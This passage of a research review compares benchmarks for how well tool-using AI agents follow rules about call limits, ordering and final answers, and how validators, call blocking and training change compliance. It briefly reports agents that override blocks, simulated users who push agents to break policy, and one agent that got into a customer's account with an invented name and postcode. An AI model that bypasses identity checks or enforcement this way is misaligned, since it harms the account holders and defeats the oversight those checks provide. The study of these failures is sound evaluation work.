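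| OpenAI o3 | 8.2% | 8.0% | 11.8% | 11.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 7.7% | 10.7% | 21.3% | 22.7% |

No model solved a fifth of the cases without breaking a constraint. With thinking on, Claude Opus 4.6 solved the most cases, but it broke a constraint before solving more than half of them. GPT-5.2 did so in about a quarter of the cases it solved.

A model can follow every rule and still fail the task, so rule-breaking doesn't necessarily explain every failure behind a low PSR. DeepSeek-V3.2 broke at least one rule in 86.8% of instances and none in the other 13.2%, but its PSR was 9.0% or 6.5%, depending on the mode. Models that broke fewer rules may have failed this way more often.

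Thinking raised PSR for seven of the nine models, by 0.2 to 4.8 points. Ye and colleagues attribute the two exceptions, Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5, to overthinking. In one case, the agent had to find out which vehicles the European Parliament had voted to ban from sale from 2035. With thinking off, Claude's first search failed because it left out the vehicle type, but Claude then added "combustion engine" and found the answer. With thinking on, it added the vehicle type but also changed the subject of the search, which had been correct, and later attempts fixed one argument while breaking another. The example plausibly shows overthinking, but Claude's PSR fell by only 0.7 points, or between one and two cases per run, so the fall may be due to chance.

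The structure of the task made a larger difference. The table shows PSR with thinking on for the 50 cases of each structure.

| Structure | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Average of nine models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-hop | 24.7% | 10.0% | 13.3% |
| Parallel single-hop | 17.3% | 13.3% | 12.2% |
| Multi-hop | 20.7% | 23.3% | 17.0% |
| Parallel multi-hop | 10.0% | 12.7% | 6.4% |

Average PSR was lowest on parallel multi-hop cases, which combine chains with independent sub-questions. Only these cases can contain all 12 types of constraint, but the extra rules probably explain only part of the fall from single-hop cases. Given how CCTU's pipeline adds rules, a parallel multi-hop case should have about 7.5 types of constraint, compared with 6 for a single-hop case. If a model met each extra rule 80% of the time, 1.5 extra rules would lower its PSR by a little over a quarter, but the average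 fell by half. Parallel multi-hop tasks also need more calls, which gives models more chances to make a mistake.

In CCTU, models did better on multi-hop cases than on single-hop ones, even though only the multi-hop cases can contain ordering rules. The questions also differ, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of ordering rules, but it suggests that they add little difficulty.

### Which rules models broke in CCTU

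Every model broke at least one rule in more than half of instances. An average instance contains seven types of constraint, so a model can do this while still following most of its rules. If violations were independent and equally likely for each type, a model that broke each type about 9% of the time would break at least one in half of instances. Under the same assumptions, DeepSeek-V3.2, which broke at least one rule in 86.8% of instances, would break each type about 25% of the time.

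Ye and colleagues found the highest violation rates for resource constraints and for rules about the final answer. The resource constraint that models broke most often was the limit on the total number of calls. In final answers, they most often broke rules about content, largely because they summarized the tools' results and left out something the instructions required. Errors such as calling a tool that didn't exist or omitting a required argument were less common.

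The headline figure therefore overstates how often models broke rules about the pattern of their calls, since an agent that made every call correctly but left a required keyword out of its answer would also count as breaking a rule.

Ye and colleagues attribute the excess calls to training that rewards trial and error, but this remains a hypothesis. Testing it would require comparing similar models trained with and without a penalty for extra calls. The scope of the limit may also matter, because an unnecessary call to any tool counts towards a total limit but counts towards a per-tool limit only if that tool has one.

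With thinking on, GPT-5.1 broke per-tool call limits less often but total call limits much more often. Ye and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning helped the model plan its use of particular tools but also led it to explore more.

### Results on AgentLTL's benchmark

In July 2026, Elkoussy and Perez published results from running each of seven models 360 times on tasks that required between 2 and 50 calls. In the baseline setting, a program scored each trace after the run and never intervened. The table shows the share of checks each model passed and its share of correct answers.

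| Model | Full sequence | Order of particular calls | Number of calls | Exact arguments | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 68.6% | 80.5% | 88.9% | 94.4% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 62.2% | 76.2% | 98.3% | 99.6% | 98.9% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 45.0% | 60.3% | 93.2% | 95.7% | 82.8% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 29.2% | 48.9% | 94.3% | 94.8% | 50.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 15.3% | 31.2% | 95.0% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
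| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 11.9% | 24.9% | 86.4% | 68.1% | 55.6% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 11.1% | 14.4% | 87.2% | 83.0% | 32.5% |

Models passed 86% to 98% of checks on the number of calls, but only 11% to 69% of checks on the full sequence.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro nearly always gave the right answer and usually made the right number of calls with the right arguments, but it failed most checks on call order. Qwen3-Next-80B did best on order but answered fewer than half of the tasks correctly. A developer who needs only correct answers would choose DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but one who must prove that every step happened in sequence might find neither model suitable.

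### Why limits were harder in one benchmark and order in the other

AgentLTL and CCTU impose different kinds of call limits. In AgentLTL's benchmark, the right number of calls follows from the procedure. An agent told to process each of three items with `tool_b` will make three calls just by doing the task, without having to remember a separate limit. The tools always work, so it never needs to retry. In CCTU, a limit is an extra condition somewhere in a long prompt, and a search with slightly wrong arguments returns nothing. The agent then has a good reason to make another call when the limit forbids it. The 86–98% pass rates therefore don't show that the AgentLTL models would stay within a maximum when a tool failed.

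The overspending that Wu and colleagues found is independent evidence that models have trouble with maximums.

**One missing call can break a full sequence.** Missing calls can explain only a minority of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's sequence failures, assuming every task has one rule on the number of calls to each tool and one rule on the full sequence. DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed 5% of the checks on number. Each task uses at most four tools, so it made the wrong number of calls in at most about 20% of its runs. It failed 85% of the sequence checks, so in roughly two thirds of its runs or more, it made the right number of calls to each tool but in the wrong order. Missing calls could explain more of the failures for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemma-4-26B, which failed about 13% of their checks on number.

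Missing calls were much more important in *MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 285 tasks in six domains, generated from written procedure manuals. In one example, an employee needs a monitor, and the agent has to check the inventory before it assigns someone to collect one from the warehouse. If the monitor is in stock, the agent must not order a new one. A language model writes the checks for each task and separately writes a formal model of the procedure. A solver then looks for traces that pass the checks but break the formal model, or the reverse, which helps to find mistakes in either.

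Of the checks that agents failed, 58% involved a missing call, 20% a forbidden call and 2% a violation of order alone. These shares depend partly on how many checks of each kind the benchmark contains, but they suggest that agents working from a long manual are more likely to overlook a step than to do steps in the wrong order. AgentLTL's prompts spell out the whole procedure, so steps are harder to overlook.

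In AgentLTL, compliance scores typically varied by less than 5 points between the five difficulty levels, although the longest correct trace grows from about 10 calls to 50, which gives an agent more chances to break a rule about the whole sequence. Violations of order account for most of the weight that models lost, so these scores should have dropped noticeably if models had broken the required order much more often on longer tasks. It seems that models often broke it even in short procedures. Length affected accuracy more. Gemma-4-26B, for example, answered 38.9% of tasks correctly at the easiest level and 25.0% at the hardest.

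DeepSeek-V4-Pro's results best fit the explanation that AgentLTL penalizes batching. The model passed 96.1% of checks on exact arguments, some of which have to come from earlier results, so it rarely made a call before it had the necessary data. Most of the ordering rules it broke were therefore ones the data didn't require. For example, making every `tool_a` call before any `tool_b` call can break the required order without affecting the answer.

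Elkoussy and Perez also find that batching causes some ordering failures, whereas CCTU's instructions encourage the agent to batch independent calls. A model that tends to batch calls could therefore score lower on AgentLTL's benchmark and higher on CCTU.

**CCTU has few ordering rules, and many are easy to follow.** Its pipeline could add an ordering rule to only 100 of the 200 cases, each with a probability of one half, so about 50 cases should have one. At least twice as many should have a limit on total calls. Ye and colleagues report the probability that a model breaks each type of rule, but they don't say whether they divide by all cases or only by those that contain the rule. Dividing by all cases would make rare rules look easier to follow than they are. Many of the ordering rules also just require what the data already force the agent to do.

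The two sets of results can't separate the effects of these differences, because the benchmarks differ in all of them at once. The benchmarks also test different models. Both include the Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi families, but no model name appears in both. CCTU's validator also intervenes during the run, so one violation can lead to others, while AgentLTL's baseline runs without intervention.

A better comparison would run the same models on one set of tasks and change one feature at a time. For example, researchers could make AgentLTL's arithmetic tools fail occasionally and add a maximum number of calls. They could also give CCTU ordering rules that the data don't already enforce.

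### Newer models

Several developers have released stronger models since these experiments, so the scores may not describe the best current agents. *MultiVerse* (Yang, Gun and colleagues, 2026) reported results for 12 models in November 2026, including newer ones such as GPT 6 Astra and Claude Fable 5. The agents worked with simulated versions of 35 services, such as Gmail, Slack and Stripe. A typical task gave them about 150 tools, and the median reference solution used 17 calls.

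About half of the tasks include extra instructions on how the agent should act or communicate. In one task, the agent must reply to an email and then text the recipient to check it. A language model judges whether the agent followed these instructions, and the benchmark reports violations in nine categories, including one for the order of actions.

The categories with the three highest average violation rates were the content and presentation of responses, clarification and assumptions, and constraints on the process. Ordering was not among them. The best model on ordering broke 1.8% of those instructions, while the best model on process constraints broke 10.0%. Newer models can evidently follow simple ordering instructions very reliably, though this doesn't show that they could follow a 50-call procedure in exact sequence.

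In the tasks with extra instructions, 30.6% of failed attempts achieved the required outcome but broke an instruction about how to do it. This figure may be higher than in ordinary use because people designed these tasks so that the instructions would make a strong model fail.

GPT 6 Astra with OpenHands, the best combination of model and surrounding software, succeeded in 70.0% of attempts across all the tasks. This figure is not directly comparable with GPT-5.2's 18.2% on CCTU because the tasks, rules and checking methods differ.

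### How precise the figures are

CCTU has only 200 cases, so chance could easily change the order of models with similar scores. For one run on *N* cases with a success rate of *p*, the standard error is:

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*)

With 200 cases and a rate of 18%, the standard error is about 2.7 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 13% to 23%. The calculation treats the cases as a random sample of those the same method could have produced.

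Running the same 200 cases three times reduces this uncertainty less than running 600 different cases once would. Repetition averages out the randomness in the model's behaviour, but if the 200 cases are unusually easy, they are easy in every run. The standard error would stay at 2.7 points if each case always gave the same result, and would fall to 1.6 if all the cases were equally difficult and the results varied only by chance.

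GPT-5.2's PSR had a standard deviation of 1.03 points between runs. This is much less than 2.7 points, so most of the uncertainty must come from the choice of cases, and the standard error of the three-run average is about 2.5 points. The standard deviations that Ye and colleagues report with their scores cover only variation between runs, so they understate the total uncertainty.

The table applies the one-run formula to four comparisons, all with thinking on.

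| Comparison | Gap in points | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 above Claude Opus 4.6, PSR | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 above GPT-5.2, SR | 9.7 | 4.5 |
| GPT-5.2 above Kimi K2.5, PSR | 10.5 | 3.3 |
| GPT-5.2 on single-hop above parallel multi-hop, PSR | 14.7 | 7.4 |

GPT-5.2's lead in PSR over Claude Opus 4.6 could easily be chance, while its lead over Kimi K2.5 is probably real. The other two gaps are about twice their standard errors, so they are fairly convincing but not certain. These standard errors are probably too high for comparisons between models, because the models attempted the same cases and probably struggled with many of the same ones. The results for each case would allow more accurate estimates.

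None of this accounts for faults in the test cases. If some are impossible despite the human review, every model's score is too low, and repeating the tests wouldn't correct that.

AgentLTL's 360 runs per model are also not fully independent. With 12 templates, five difficulty levels and two seeds, there are at most 120 different tasks, so each model must have repeated some. Tasks from the same template also share a procedure, and a model that batches the calls in a loop at one level will probably do so at the others. In the extreme case, where results within each template are perfectly correlated, there are only 12 independent observations, and the standard error for a pass rate near 50% is about 14 points. Qwen3-Next-80B's 6-point lead over Qwen3.5-397B on the full sequence would then be weak evidence of a real difference, but its 57-point lead over Gemma-4-26B would still be too large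 to attribute to chance.

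## Whether feedback, blocking and training improve compliance

An agent that breaks a rule can sometimes correct its mistake if it gets an error message and the rule allows a second attempt. Developers can also block forbidden calls before they run, or train the model to make fewer of them.

### Repair after an error message

CCTU's validator sends the agent a detailed message after each violation. Ye and colleagues measured how often each model then corrected its error. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate, at 65.36%, and no other model reached 60%. OpenAI o3 had the lowest, at 18.57%.

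Repair also explains the gap between CCTU's two scores, because SR includes cases solved after a corrected violation and PSR doesn't. With thinking on, the gap was 19.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 6.3 for GPT-5.2, which broke fewer rules but was worse at recovering. A small gap can mean that a model rarely breaks rules or that it rarely recovers after breaking them. Poor recovery is the likelier explanation for o3, which had a gap of 3.7 points and a PSR of only 8.2%.

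An agent can correct most of its errors and still fail most cases. If it corrects each error 65% of the time, independently of the others, it will correct every error in a run with three errors only 27% of the time. With thinking on, DeepSeek-V3.2 corrected 52.77% of its errors, but it made so many that its SR was only 18.0%.

The correction rate also depends on which rules a model breaks. Models were relatively good at correcting malformed calls, and worse at correcting violations of rules about the pattern of calls or the final answer. Because CCTU always sends a message, these rates don't show how much the message helps.

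In the forest and satellite case, Seed-2.0-Pro with thinking on first paired `academic_paper_finder` with the wrong tool. The validator's message listed the two tools that had to be called together, but the model reasoned that it had already used the other tool, called `academic_paper_finder` alone and got the same error again.

With thinking off, the model also began by calling `academic_paper_finder` alone. After receiving the same message, it called both tools together and got a result. The model could therefore act on the message despite its confusing "one of" wording.

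Thinking noticeably raised the correction rates of Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5-Plus. The other five models showed no such improvement, and some did worse. Ye and colleagues think longer reasoning can make a model more confident in a wrong approach.

### Two ways of blocking in AgentLTL

Elkoussy and Perez retested their seven models with AgentLTL checking each call before execution. Under "block and warn", the agent could override a rejection by immediately repeating the call. Under "soft block", it couldn't, and the run ended after three violations of the same rule.

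| Model | Compliance, no blocking | Block and warn | Soft block | Correct answers, no blocking | Block and warn | Soft block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 | 32.5% | 30.0% | 27.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 | 50.8% | 91.1% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 | 43.3% | 40.3% | 41.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 | 55.6% | 78.6% | 32.5% |
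| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 | 98.9% | 84.2% | 91.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 | 94.4% | 71.1% | 64.4% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 | 82.8% | 76.7% | 59.7% |

Block and warn raised compliance for five of the seven models, with the largest gain for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Some improvement is unsurprising because the software stops many forbidden calls from running.

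The effect on accuracy was much less favourable. Five of the seven models became less accurate, and the average rose by about 2 points only because Gemma-4-31B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash improved so much. Elkoussy and Perez attribute the gains partly to warnings that kept models working when they would otherwise have stopped too early.

With blocking, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pass rate on full-sequence rules rose from 15.3% to 66.4%, but its pass rate on exact arguments fell from 96.1% to 76.2% and its accuracy fell by 23 points. Blocking made the model follow the required order more often but apparently disrupted the calculation.

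Soft block generally did worse. Elkoussy and Perez call it the worst setting for four models, but in their detailed results it comes last for three models on compliance and five on accuracy. An agent can't recover once its run ends, so the difference between the two settings roughly indicates how many mistakes a model could have corrected. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's compliance was 0.867 with unlimited chances to recover and 0.530 without them. Qwen3.5-397B was an exception, doing better under soft block on both compliance and accuracy.

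Models rarely used the override, repeating a blocked call unchanged after only about 4% of warnings about arguments given in the prompt and 1% of warnings about the full sequence. The paper counts every other response as "listening", but a different call can still be wrong. Gemma-4-26B triggered about 96,000 of these two kinds of intervention in 360 runs, more than 260 per run. Even if one bad call can trigger several interventions, the model was clearly not learning much from them.

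### Agent-C's perfect conformance

When a model proposes a call that the policy forbids, Agent-C makes it generate another. Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench's 115 retail and 50 airline tasks. They also wrote 17 adversarial tasks for each domain, in which a simulated user tries to get the agent to break the policy.

Conformance, the share of runs with no policy violation, rose to 100% from 77.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 83.7% for GPT-5. The two starting figures combine ordinary and adversarial tasks, which gave very different results:

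| Model and domain | Conformance without Agent-C, ordinary tasks | Conformance without Agent-C, adversarial tasks | Ordinary tasks solved without Agent-C | Ordinary tasks solved with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% | 23.5% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 47.1% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% | 70.6% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 78.4% | 38.0% | 42.8% |

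A task counts as solved only if the agent also followed the policy, so Agent-C can turn a failure into a success by preventing a violation. This seldom happened in the airline tasks. Agent-C eliminated violations that had affected 30% of Claude's runs, but Claude solved only 1.5% more of the tasks.

Blocking can help the agent finish a task if the forbidden call would have done lasting damage. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes cases where a check before execution prevented a wrong database change that would have made the task unrecoverable.

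The gains were larger for weaker models. Qwen3-32B's conformance on ordinary retail tasks rose from 37.7% to 100%, and the share of those tasks it solved rose from 25.5% to 53.3%. Across ordinary retail and airline tasks, Agent-C increased this model's average time per task by 44%, from 333 to 480 seconds.

These results measure the agent and its enforcer together. Kamath and colleagues prove that Agent-C never lets through a call that breaks the written rules. If the model can't produce a permitted call after a set number of attempts, Agent-C issues a harmless error call instead. An agent that never found a permitted call would score 100% for conformance and solve no tasks. *Soteria* (2026), which describes a similar system that also verifies the agent's plans, reports 100% conformance on airline tasks from τ²-bench but a compliant success rate of 50.8%. To compare the models themselves,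 an evaluator would also need to count the forbidden calls each one proposed.

The guarantee also covers only the rules that have been written down. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) describes a τ-bench run in which a customer wanted to change a delivery address but was reluctant to share identifying details. The GPT-OSS-20B agent called the identity lookup with an invented name, John Doe, and the postcode 12345. The lookup accepted them, the agent gained access to an account, and the benchmark counted the run as a success. A rule requiring a successful lookup before any change would have allowed this. To catch it, the enforcer would also have to check where the name and postcode came from.

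### Blocking without a way forward

Sah and colleagues found that blocking calls helped little when a language model checked them. They used two fairly small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. In each system, the same model planned the next step, proposed a call and then checked it. If the call failed the check, the model could revise it, but after three rejections in one turn the last proposal ran anyway.

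The verifier caught as many as 94% of forbidden proposals, but the agent solved at most 5.3% of tasks without a violation. The extra planning and checking used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens as the ordinary agent. Giving the verifier the full policy made no consistent difference.

They attribute this mainly to poor recovery after a block, but their data suggest that the models did poorly even without one. Among runs with no tool errors, those with a rejection reached the right final state 18.7% of the time, and those without a rejection did so only 21.3% of the time.

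Small models can benefit from blocking. With Agent-C, Qwen3-8B solved 42.1% of ordinary retail tasks, up from 11.3%. One likely reason the studies' results differ is that Agent-C uses a program to check its rules. The studies also define violations differently. Sah and colleagues count invented identifiers, which GPT-OSS-20B used in 93.7% of its retail runs.

An agent whose call is blocked may also need to know what to do instead. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) combines blocking with advice on the next permitted call. In one example, an agent tries to book a train from Toronto to Chicago before checking the distance. MENTOR blocks the booking, quotes the rule and gives the agent the distance-check call to make, with the cities filled in. It also prevents the agent from finishing while a required step is outstanding.

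A task counted as solved only if all five runs succeeded. On 57 retail tasks, Gemma 4 solved 16% without help, 19% with AgentSpec, which blocks calls according to fixed rules, and 40% with MENTOR. AgentSpec's rules came from the same automated process as MENTOR's, so MENTOR's advice probably accounts for much of the difference. But the two systems also interpret tool results differently, so the comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of the advice.

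Advice helps only if the model can follow it, and Llama 3.1 sometimes struggled to. It did better when Anand and colleagues changed the probabilities of the words it could generate, ruling out forbidden tools and favouring useful ones. This raised its results from roughly 5–20% to 30–60% across four sets of tasks. The method requires access to the model's word probabilities, which commercial providers generally don't offer in full.

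### Training on the compliance score

Training could reduce violations without a live validator. Elkoussy and Perez trained the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B on 300 examples from 15 simplified templates. Each example had four available tools and needed at most eight calls. Some included an unrelated extra call at the start or end to keep the model from memorizing fixed sequences.

The model made 16 attempts at each example, and the training method, called GRPO, made the attempts with above-average rewards more likely in future. The reward was:

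*R* = 0.5*C* + 0.25*A* + 0.25*D*

*C* is the compliance score and *D* is the reward for closeness to the reference trajectory, based on edit distance. *A* is 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for a wrong answer in the right format and 0 otherwise. For example, an attempt with a compliance score of 0.8, a correct answer and one unnecessary call would get 0.40 + 0.25 + 0.09 = 0.74. The same attempt with a wrong answer in the right format would get 0.52.

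| Test | Tasks | Correct before | Correct after | Compliance before | Compliance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training templates with new numbers | 83 | 4.8% | 67.5% | 0.564 | 0.850 |
| Training templates with extra calls | 100 | 12.0% | 46.0% | 0.619 | 0.769 |
| Unseen patterns | 39 | 7.7% | 46.2% | 0.628 | 0.803 |
| New tool names | 39 | 23.1% | 61.5% | 0.647 | 0.772 |
| Full benchmark | 360 | 13.4% | 57.2% | 0.562 | 0.775 |

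After training, the small model gave 18 correct answers out of 39 on unseen patterns, up from 3. It made slightly fewer calls, so the improvement didn't come from trying more things. On the full benchmark, the average number of calls fell from 50.5 to 9.1, because the untrained model had often cycled through the tools without making progress. The trained model had a higher compliance score than DeepSeek-V4-Pro without blocking, and gave more correct answers than Gemma-4-31B.

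The unseen patterns were a loop and a series of branches, and the training templates contained both elements in other combinations. One benchmark template is a better test of transfer because it relied on tools and a search procedure absent from training. Accuracy on it rose from 13.3% to 46.7%, and compliance rose from 0.606 to 0.724.

Training didn't raise accuracy above zero on the benchmark template with the most complicated control flow, which combines nested loops with branches. Elkoussy and Perez point out that the reward can't guide a model that never produces even a partly correct trace. GRPO learns from differences between attempts, so it has nothing to reinforce if all 16 fail equally badly.

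On a simpler template with nested loops, the model answered one of seven tasks correctly after training, down from six, and its compliance fell from 0.956 to 0.560. The untrained model's very short traces could explain its high compliance, but not its six correct answers.

The experiment used only one small model and arithmetic tools that never fail, so it doesn't show whether training would help a larger model or one that has to recover from errors. It also compared the trained model only with the untrained one, so rewarding correct answers and closeness to the reference trajectory might have produced much of the improvement without the compliance score.

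The reward and the test also use the same six kinds of rule, so higher compliance shows that the model learned to satisfy these kinds of rule on new tasks, but not that it became better at following rules in general. For example, none of the six requires calls in the same round or sets a limit that leaves the agent to decide how to use its calls. Testing the trained model on CCTU would cover both of these cases.
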